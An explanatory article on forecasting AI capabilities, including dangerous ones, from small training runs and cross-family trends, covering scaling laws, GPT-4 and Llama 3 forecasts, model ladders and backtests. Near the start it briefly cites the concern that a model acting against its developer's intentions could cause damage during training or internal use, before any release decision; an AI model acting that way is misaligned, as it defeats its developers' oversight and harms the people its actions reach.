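# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from smaller models, and what happens to the forecasts when training methods change

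## What is forecast, from what, and what counts as a training paradigm

Capability forecasting means estimating, before an AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. The models are general-purpose ones, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that a training process tunes on text, images and other data. The developer chooses the size of the network, the data and the amount of computing, but does not program the model's abilities directly, and learns only after training whether it can prove a theorem or break into a server. Forecasters focus mainly on abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

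One reason to forecast from smaller models is the cost of training large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for a single frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. At these prices, a developer cannot train the full model several times to find settings that work. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave this as its main reason for building methods that behave predictably across scales.

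The other reason is safety, because protecting a model against theft, building filters against misuse and drafting rules all take time. The *Expert Survey* (2025) of research priorities in AI reliability and security argues for forecasting because, with enough foresight, safeguards need not lag behind the capabilities that require them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers experiment on small versions of a planned model. Depending on the results, a developer could test more often during training, or delay training until it had met certain safety and security milestones.

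Testing the finished model and withholding it if it proves dangerous may be enough to prevent misuse by outsiders, provided nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that this is not enough if a model acts against its developer's intentions, because it could do its damage during training or internal use, before any decision about release.

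### A chain of three links

A forecast of danger usually requires three estimates. The forecaster first estimates the model's loss from the compute a developer plans to use, then uses the loss to estimate the model's score on some test, and finally judges from that score whether the model could do real harm.

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Loss* is the model's average error at its training task, so lower is better. A language model's task is usually to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave it a probability of one in four, and 0.69 if the probability was one in two.

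A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that connects loss, or sometimes a test score, to compute, model size or data. OpenAI used a common form of it to forecast the loss of GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute and L is the predicted loss. The constant c is a floor: more compute cannot lower the loss below it, because text is never wholly predictable. The constant a sets the height of the curve above that floor, and the *exponent* b, a negative number, sets how fast the loss falls. If b is −0.05, ten times the compute leaves 89% of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times the compute leaves 71%. With b at −0.10, the figures are 79% and 50%. Two curves that almost coincide over a few small training runs can therefore be far apart at the scale of the full-scale run.

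Anyone worried about cyberattacks cares less about loss itself than about performance on *downstream tasks*, which are tests of ability that differ from the training task, such as answering exam questions or writing a working program. Accuracy on such a test typically starts at the level of guessing and ends near a ceiling, so forecasters often use an S-shaped curve to predict it from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this assumes the average loss is enough to predict the score on every task, and that the relation really is S-shaped. Some forecasters skip loss and fit the curve directly to compute, an approach that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses as one of its baselines.

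The assumption about average loss sometimes holds up well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes, using different methods to stretch a limited stock of data. When they plotted average accuracy on five language tests against loss, all the models fell on one curve. But an average over all text can hide a lot about a single skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still treats overall loss as predictable before training and sudden transitions in single abilities as the reason extrapolation fails.

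The last step in a forecast is to infer from a test score what a model could do in the real world. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomous action. These tests nearly always use a substitute for the harmful task, because testing directly whether a model could help start an epidemic, for example, would be too dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart describe the resulting difficulty as a sampling problem. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers work on aren't drawn from that set, so the model's success rate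 on them could differ.

For misuse, the danger also depends on the person using the model. Researchers speak of *uplift*, the amount by which a model improves what someone could have done without it, and they measure it in experiments with human subjects that can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a shortcut, a regression that estimates harmful uplift U from public benchmark scores BM:

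U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

The weights β would come from experiments already done on older models. This is sensible because new models arrive faster than studies of them can finish, but it works only if a given benchmark score keeps meaning the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that gives some reason to doubt this. Models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

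Forecasters fit all these links on models that already exist. They take the loss curve from past training runs, the score curve from models whose loss and scores they know, and the judgement of danger from studies of systems already in use. The forecast is h(g(f(C))), where f turns compute C into loss, g turns loss into a score, and h turns the score into a judgement of danger. All three functions also depend on how the developer made the models, which the notation omits. An error in f carries through g and h into the final forecast.

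### How much can change between one model and the next

A *recipe* is everything a developer holds fixed when only the scale changes: the *architecture* (the design of the network), the mix of data, the training objective, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and the later stages of training. Models of different sizes that one developer makes with the same recipe form a *model family*. The three functions are most likely to stay the same within a family. But developers change their recipes often, and the effect on a forecast depends on how fundamental the change is.

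The mildest changes to a training method replace a single component, such as the activation function, which is the simple formula that each unit in a network applies to its input before passing the result on. Developers have replaced the standard activation function several times. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped such components in and out of a small model and measured the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. New activation functions brought small gains, and most single changes brought less than a factor of two. Reversing four such changes together hardly changed the scaling exponent. A forecaster can therefore shift the old curve by a roughly constant factor of compute, and measure that factor with a few small runs. The largest models in these experiments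 had only 29 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by commercial standards, so assuming that the factor stays constant at full scale is itself an extrapolation.

A new architecture can change a scaling law's exponent, which determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. Until about 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory. The transformer, the design behind most leading models today, uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of everything it has read so far. Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for the two. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Because the gap widens with scale, no single correction factor will convert a forecast for one architecture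 into a forecast for the other.

These cases can overlap. How a developer divides compute between a bigger network and more data is part of the recipe, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the improved division Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 brings larger gains at larger scales.

A *training paradigm* is broader than either. It is the general way in which developers make frontier models in a given period. For some years that meant *pretraining* a transformer to predict text, then adjusting it comparatively lightly. Developers then added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and the training process rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. OpenAI had already used a version based on human feedback on GPT-4, and reported that it made no significant difference to the model's exam results,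 which seemed to come mostly from pretraining. The scale and purpose of reinforcement learning changed later. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that the scores of its reasoning model o1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. By July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) described pretraining followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning for the larger model alone cost $2.6 million.

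Adding reinforcement learning changes a forecaster's problem more than a new architecture does, because a new architecture still lets forecasters plot loss against compute. Reinforcement learning adds a second compute budget with its own returns, and it trains the model to earn reward rather than to predict text accurately. The old scaling law may still predict pretraining loss well but fail to predict what the finished model can do. Developers also had less experience with scaling reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) contrasts pretraining, where developers had settled on recipes that scale predictably, with reinforcement learning, which had no clear standard and where a method that led at small budgets could fall behind at large ones.

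### Small runs and industry trends

Forecasters get their data mainly from a set of small models or from the early part of one long training run. In the first case, a developer trains the small models with the recipe it intends to use for the large one, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the planned size. As an example of the second, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* fits curves to the first 80,000 steps of a run and checks them at step 1.4 million, roughly 18 times further on. Both methods require knowledge of the recipe, which outsiders seldom have. OpenAI, for example, did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute, data or method.

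People outside the companies therefore look at models that many developers have already released, and fit trends to their scores against compute, general ability or date. The *Expert Survey* highlights work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who used small models' benchmark results to predict new behaviours in larger ones and called the resulting curves observational scaling laws. The evaluation organisation METR tracks public models over time, most recently in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A trend across released models mixes many training recipes, and the forecaster bets that improvements will keep arriving at about the same pace. This makes the forecast less vulnerable to an ordinary new method than a curve fitted to small runs, but more vulnerable to a method that arrives early or brings an unusually large improvement.

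Both kinds of forecast concern a model that does not exist yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one finished model and uses a small sample of queries to estimate how likely it is to misbehave across the far larger number it will receive in use.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these forecasts. Some think a developer that keeps its training recipe steady can learn the important things about a large model from small runs alone. Others think trends across model families are enough, because models from different developers improve in similar enough ways that their public results can be used to predict the next model's capabilities. A third group, which includes Barnett and Thiergart, thinks neither method is reliable enough to base a safety decision on, because a dangerous ability may appear without the warning signs that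 the forecast relies on.

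## The view that small training runs can predict a large one

Researchers have documented since 2017 that a model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. Developers can therefore fit a curve to a few cheap runs and extend it to predict the loss of a larger one. OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-4 before its training had finished, and Meta used fitted curves to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

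### Power laws for loss

At the Chinese technology company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, looked for the best model at every portion, and scored all the models on the same held-out data. The error followed a power law:

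ε(m) = αm^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the problem, and β is the exponent, a negative number. Theorists had mostly expected −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell much more slowly with added data than theory suggested. With the image classifiers' exponent of −0.309, halving the error takes about nine times as much data. Halving the loss of the word-level language models, whose exponent was −0.066, would take roughly 39,000 times as much.

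The power law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. A model trained on very little data does no better than guessing, and with enough data the error should level off at a floor. Runs too small to beat guessing therefore provide no information about the power law's slope.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. On word prediction, two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent. On character prediction, a newer optimizer cut the loss by about 5% and hardly changed the exponent. But Gundlach and colleagues later measured different exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so the pattern does not hold for every change of design.

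Some of the larger language models had higher error than the power law predicted. The Baidu team treated this as a sign of poor settings, and closed much of the gap by raising the batch size (the amount of data behind each update) and the learning rate (the size of each update). So the power law describes well-tuned models, and a large run can miss its forecast because the developer chose poor settings.

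Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the work to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They fitted separate power laws for how loss falls with model size, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude. The shape of the network made little difference, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. This helps forecasters, because a small model is never an exact scaled-down copy of the large one.

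All the main runs used the same collection of web text, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and passages of 1,024 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on the tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning. A developer can therefore reuse the form of the law from another project but has to measure the constants again.

The formula that later forecasters most often build on comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted:

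L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must train a larger model on less data or a smaller one on more, and can use the formula to find the best balance.

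DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same compute, and its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. One of the analyses behind the choice had used no run larger than 3×10^21 operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. The result also corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

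This forecast correctly identified the better design, but it is weaker evidence that the formula predicts the loss accurately. One reason is that Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, which itself lowers loss, and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a direct test of the formula on runs from the Hoffmann data. The formula fitted well when researchers included every run, but when they fitted it only to low-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times the compute, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

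### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes two predictions that OpenAI made before it knew the results, which makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

The first prediction was of GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI measured on its large internal codebase, none of it in the training data. OpenAI trained small models with the same methodology as GPT-4 and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses. The report describes the size of these models loosely ("at most 10,000x less compute"), but according to its abstract, none used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run started, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss, without looking at any partial results. The prediction was very close, as a chart in the report shows, but OpenAI did not give the values of a, b and c or a figure for the error.

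The second prediction was about HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that this relationship held approximately:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side is zero if the model always succeeds and rises as it fails more often. A value of 1 corresponds to a geometric mean pass rate of 37%, and a value of 0.5 to 61%.

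The formula breaks down if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well small models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before that training began. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one on the published chart, and nearly as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

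The omitted problems matter for safety. If small models never succeed at a task, a forecaster has no pass rate above zero to extrapolate, and tests of a dangerous ability may show only failures until some model acquires it.

OpenAI also acknowledged some abilities remained hard to predict. Performance on a single programming problem could get worse as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, had collected whole tasks on which larger models did worse. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Accuracy fell with size among earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

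Outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4 forecasts, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on Pythia, a public family of eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. In a *backtest* on mathematics problems, they fitted the law to versions trained with less compute and used it to predict the performance of the version trained with the most. When the models had one attempt per problem, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When they had 10,000 attempts and any success counted, the fit had to include models within about a factor of 30.

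OpenAI's gap was at least 1,000-fold. The difference may come partly from OpenAI's choice of problems and partly from its work to make training behave predictably across scales. Schaeffer and colleagues had to use unfinished versions of models that other people had trained. They did find one relationship that was more stable, between the pass rate and the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. To use this relationship before training the target model, though, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability.

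### From compute to task loss to accuracy

Meta used a related idea for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, ordinary scaling laws were not enough because they usually predict only the loss on text and can be noisy when fitted to small runs. So Meta split the forecast into two steps, linked by *task loss*, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answers on a particular test.

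*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its flagship model's accuracy on benchmarks. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 operations each, and found the best model size for each amount of compute. It fitted a line from compute to task loss using only these models. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, adding models from the older Llama 2 family, which had used more compute. The published example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, even though the flagship model used 3.8×10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs.

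This is a long extrapolation, although the report shows it for only one test. The Llama 2 models had a different data mix and tokenizer, so the link between task loss and accuracy seems to have held despite a moderate change in training setup. But the two families had nearly the same architecture, so the result does not show whether the link would hold after a larger change.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute the method needs and tested it on more tasks. A *model ladder* is a fixed set of small models with the same recipe as the target. Theirs had 16 models: four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on four different amounts of data. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with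 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined.

For the first step, they used the Hoffmann formula with task loss in place of ordinary loss. For the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 snapshots of the ladder models taken during training. Across eight multiple-choice tests, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. When they tried to predict accuracy from size and data in a single step, the average error was above 30 points.

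The averages hide large differences between tests. On four of the eight, including MMLU, the forecasts were within about 2 points of the actual scores. On ARC Challenge, where Meta had forecast well, they were 10 to 11 points too low. Bhagia and colleagues could cut that error to 1–3 points by using loss on general web text instead of task loss, but this made the MMLU forecasts worse. Someone forecasting a new model has to choose a measure before knowing which will be more accurate.

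The forecasts also depend on the format of the test. In these forecasts, the model's answer was the option whose text it gave the highest probability. Small models do better than chance in this format. When they have to pick a letter (A, B, C or D), they score at chance until they reach several billion parameters, so the ladder gives no usable signal. To forecast MMLU in the letter format, Bhagia and colleagues needed snapshots from the target models' own training, up to about halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the way through the 13-billion-parameter run. This brought their errors below half a point but lost most of the saving in compute.

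### A forecast worked by hand

Bhagia and colleagues published their fitted formulas, so anyone can reproduce a forecast with a calculator. Take the smaller target's accuracy on MMLU. The model has N = 6.89 billion parameters and trained on D = 3.95 trillion tokens. The first formula gives its task loss:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

N^0.23 is about 183, so the size term is 38.07/183 = 0.208. D^0.24 is about 1,055, so the data term is 100.09/1,055 = 0.095. The predicted task loss is 0.45 + 0.208 + 0.095 = 0.753.

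The second formula turns this into accuracy:

Accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

With L = 0.753, the exponent is −0.642, and e^−0.642 is 0.526. The predicted accuracy is then 1 − 0.74/1.526, or 51.5%. The same formulas give 39% for the largest run in the ladder, which used about 1/83 of the compute. The forecast is therefore more than 12 percentage points above anything in the ladder.

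The model scored about 49%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was only 0.6 points off, and the hand calculation is probably worse because the published constants are rounded. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be between 0.225 and 0.235. With everything else unchanged, 0.225 gives a forecast of 49.6% and 0.235 gives 53.4%. Rounding one exponent to two decimal places therefore leaves a range of almost four points, even in this fairly short extrapolation.

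### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, have since studied why some tests are easier to forecast than others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used ladder models to predict how the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model would score on 30 tests, including tests of mathematics and programming. They measured *noise* as how much a model's score varied over the last 30 snapshots of its training. Noisier tests tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65, so some of the error depends on which snapshot the developer happens to score. On tests such as MMLU, the errors were around 2–3%.

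Developers can reduce noise. Averaging results over several snapshots improved the forecasts, as did replacing accuracy with a smoother measure. Neither method would help forecast an ability that small models lack completely.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast training runs, using 682 real ones. Each model was given the first 20% of a run, together with its settings, description and code, and had to predict the rest. A skill score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. The best curve-fitting program, which used no information about the experiment beyond the curve, scored 0.62.

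So the early shape of an ordinary loss curve provides most of the information needed to predict the rest. Forecasts were worse for reinforcement learning, whose curves are noisier, and for runs by members of the public, who had often logged few points. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Showing the language models the results of related runs cut their errors on loss curves by more than a third, which fits the idea that a training recipe becomes predictable through experience with it.

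In one part of the study, Zhao and colleagues trained a set of models with code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the visible part of the curve didn't reflect them. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46% of the time. This suggests that a forecaster who understands a new method can sometimes predict its effect when curve fitting can't. But this was one small experiment, and ranking two runs is easier than predicting how good either will be.

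This kind of forecast also comes later than one from a ladder, because the developer has already begun the large run. It could still give some warning before the model is finished.

### What each study held fixed

All these results depend on the small and large models having much in common. The table lists what stayed the same in the main studies and what changed apart from scale. The jump is the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest small run.

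| Study | Jump in compute | Held fixed | Changed apart from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | No separate target | Within each field: source of data, held-out data, error measure | Batch size and learning rate, often retuned; some designs and optimizers, for comparison |
| Kaplan and colleagues | No separate target | Web text, tokenizer, passage length, transformer design | Network shape; optimizer for the largest models |
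| Hoffmann and colleagues | About 190 (one of three analyses) | Transformer design; less than one pass through the data; learning-rate schedule matched to the length of the run | Between Gopher and Chinchilla: optimizer, details of the tokenizer, data weights |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | At least 1,000 | "The same methodology", without details | Not published |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | About 3,800 | For the first step: data mix and tokenizer | For the second step: Llama 2's data mix and tokenizer |
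| Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 | Architecture, data mix, form of the learning-rate schedule, stage of training | Learning rate, batch size and warm-up |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Reliable up to about 100 | Model family and training text | Amount of training completed |

A fixed recipe includes rules for adjusting some settings to the model's size. For example, Bhagia and colleagues gave their smallest model a learning rate about three times that of the 7-billion-parameter target, because small networks tolerate larger updates. If such a rule stops working at a scale nobody has tried, the large model will fall short of the forecast even though its developer did not deliberately change the recipe.

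Supporters of small-run forecasting reasonably argue that developers can refit the curve when the training recipe changes. A new ladder of small runs takes around 1% of a large run's compute, and the developer knows exactly what it has changed. Meta did this when it chose the data for Llama 3. It trained several small models on each candidate mix, predicted a large model's performance on that mix, and then checked the most promising candidate with a bigger run.

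Predicting a large training run from small ones assumes that small models react to a change in the same way as large ones. Heineman and colleagues checked this with 25 collections of training text, asking whether a collection that was better than another for a small model was also better for a model with a billion parameters. How often this held depended heavily on the test used to compare the models. It held more often on tests where the differences between models were large compared with the noise.

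In Llama 3, the effect of a training change did not carry over from a small model to a large one. Meta tried ending pretraining with a short phase that included practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A forecast that added the small model's gain would have overestimated the large model's score. It would be more worrying for safety if a change did little for small models and a lot for large ones, because the forecast would then be too low.

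A new ladder of small models also covers only the training stages that those models go through. Bhagia and colleagues scored their target models after the first stage of pretraining, before a final phase on selected data, and Meta's published forecast was also for pretraining. To forecast a finished model, a developer would need small runs that include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and would need to know that those stages scale as predictably as pretraining.

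## The view that trends across many model families can predict the next one

Outsiders cannot train a series of small versions of a model, of increasing size, without its training recipe. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) had no training compute figures for most frontier models because developers no longer publish them.

Outsiders can see how released models score on tests, and scores on different tests tend to rise together. A model that does well on exam questions usually writes better programs too. A forecaster can therefore combine many scores into one or a few numbers for general ability, track those numbers across generations of models, and extend the trend. People who trust this method think that differences in training recipes mostly affect how much ability a model gets from its compute, and have much less effect on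 which abilities go together.

### Pooling models from different developers

The simplest approach fits one curve to models from all families. David Owen did this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), Owen's best versions used an S-shaped curve from training compute to score, with the same constants for every family. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Owen could predict the aggregate score but not performance on individual tasks. The aggregate is easier to predict partly because errors on separate tasks cancel out. This makes the method less useful for safety, because a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of server, is more like a single task than an average.

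Fitting one curve to all families also ignores that some developers get much more out of their compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) allowed for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They tabulated the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight tests, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, then the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on.

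The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, compared with the roughly one eighth expected if the eight tests had been unrelated and equally variable. The first three components together explained about 97%. The first is close to a weighted average of all the tests, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

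Their scaling law has two parts. The first converts compute into ability:

S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

S_m is the list of model m's component scores and C_m is its training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f belong to the family f, and they carry the effect of the recipe. Within a family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The second part converts ability into the error rate E_m on some harder test:

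σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Here σ⁻¹ undoes the S-shaped curve, and β and α have no subscript f, so two models with the same component scores should do equally well on the harder test, whoever made them and however much compute they used. This lets a forecaster fit one curve to models from every developer. It also gives a common unit for ability, and Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it.

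To test the method, they fitted it to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then used it to predict the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks on which earlier researchers had seen sudden jumps, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Results from many models, instead of a handful, showed that the jumps were steep but smooth curves, and models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part began. Predictions from compute alone were much less accurate. On two tests of models acting as agents, which carry out a task over many steps, the method accurately predicted GPT-4's score from clearly weaker models.

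Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when the team checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

These successes are limited because the forecasts start from the target model's own scores on ordinary tests. Somebody had to train and test GPT-4 before the method could predict how it would do as an agent. Forecasting an untrained model would require calculating its S_m from its compute and its family's two constants, but a new family's constants are unknown and can be far from the usual values. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, got far more ability from their compute than the other families did. Ruan and colleagues suspect this is because the compute figures left out the compute used to generate that text.

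Polo and colleagues reduced the amount of information needed about a new family. Their method, Sloth, models a few underlying skills:

θ_ik = α_ik + β_k · (log s, log t, log s · log t)

Here θ_ik is the level of skill k in a model from family i, s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The slopes β_k are the same for all families. Only the starting level α_ik differs, and it accounts for everything particular to the family, including data quality and later training stages. One small model is enough to estimate α_ik, and the shared slopes then predict the skills of larger models in the family. Polo and colleagues collected results for 30 families on 12 tests. They hid all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the rest. Their errors were often lower than those of rival methods, including one based on Owen's.

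When Polo and colleagues combined two public leaderboards, Sloth predicted best with three skills. *Reasoning* depended mainly on the size of the model, while *knowledge* depended on both size and data. *Instruction following* rose sharply with instruction tuning, a later stage that trains a model to do what users ask. The same stage had mixed effects on the other two skills, so a change in training method can greatly improve one skill and leave the others about the same. Sloth can capture such a change once a model with the new training exists, but can't predict the change beforehand. Polo and colleagues say their main limitation is that Sloth needs at least one model from the family. They also warn that their most flexible version may fail for a model very unlike those in the data.

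### Six methods tested on past models

Someone forecasting next year's best model usually has no member of its family to test. Pimpale and colleagues therefore compared methods that need only broad facts about a model. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Some methods predict test scores directly from that input with an S-shaped curve. The others first predict general ability with a straight line, then use an S-shaped curve to turn ability into a score. They tried two measures of ability, which makes six methods in total.

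The two measures were Ruan and colleagues' first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these comparisons. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. To adjust for this, Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Hoffmann formula. They counted only pretraining compute, not the compute used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning before an answer.

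The backtest used 38 openly available models and six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. This procedure, called an *expanding window*, keeps later results out of each forecast.

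They first checked how well each quantity predicted scores across all the models. The first component had a root-mean-square error (an average that gives extra weight to large misses) of 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 percentage points. The error was 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date predicted scores least accurately because companies release weak models alongside strong ones. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 56% on MMLU-PRO, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while a Llama model with one billion parameters released in the same month scored 17%.

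For the complete forecasts, they therefore measured errors only on *frontier* models, meaning those that no earlier model (or, for forecasts from compute, no model with less compute) had beaten. The errors were:

| Route to the test score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

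The best method used release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the score. The method that used Elo as the intermediate step came second. Release date was a better predictor than compute when the forecast went through a measure of general ability, but compute was slightly better at predicting the score directly.

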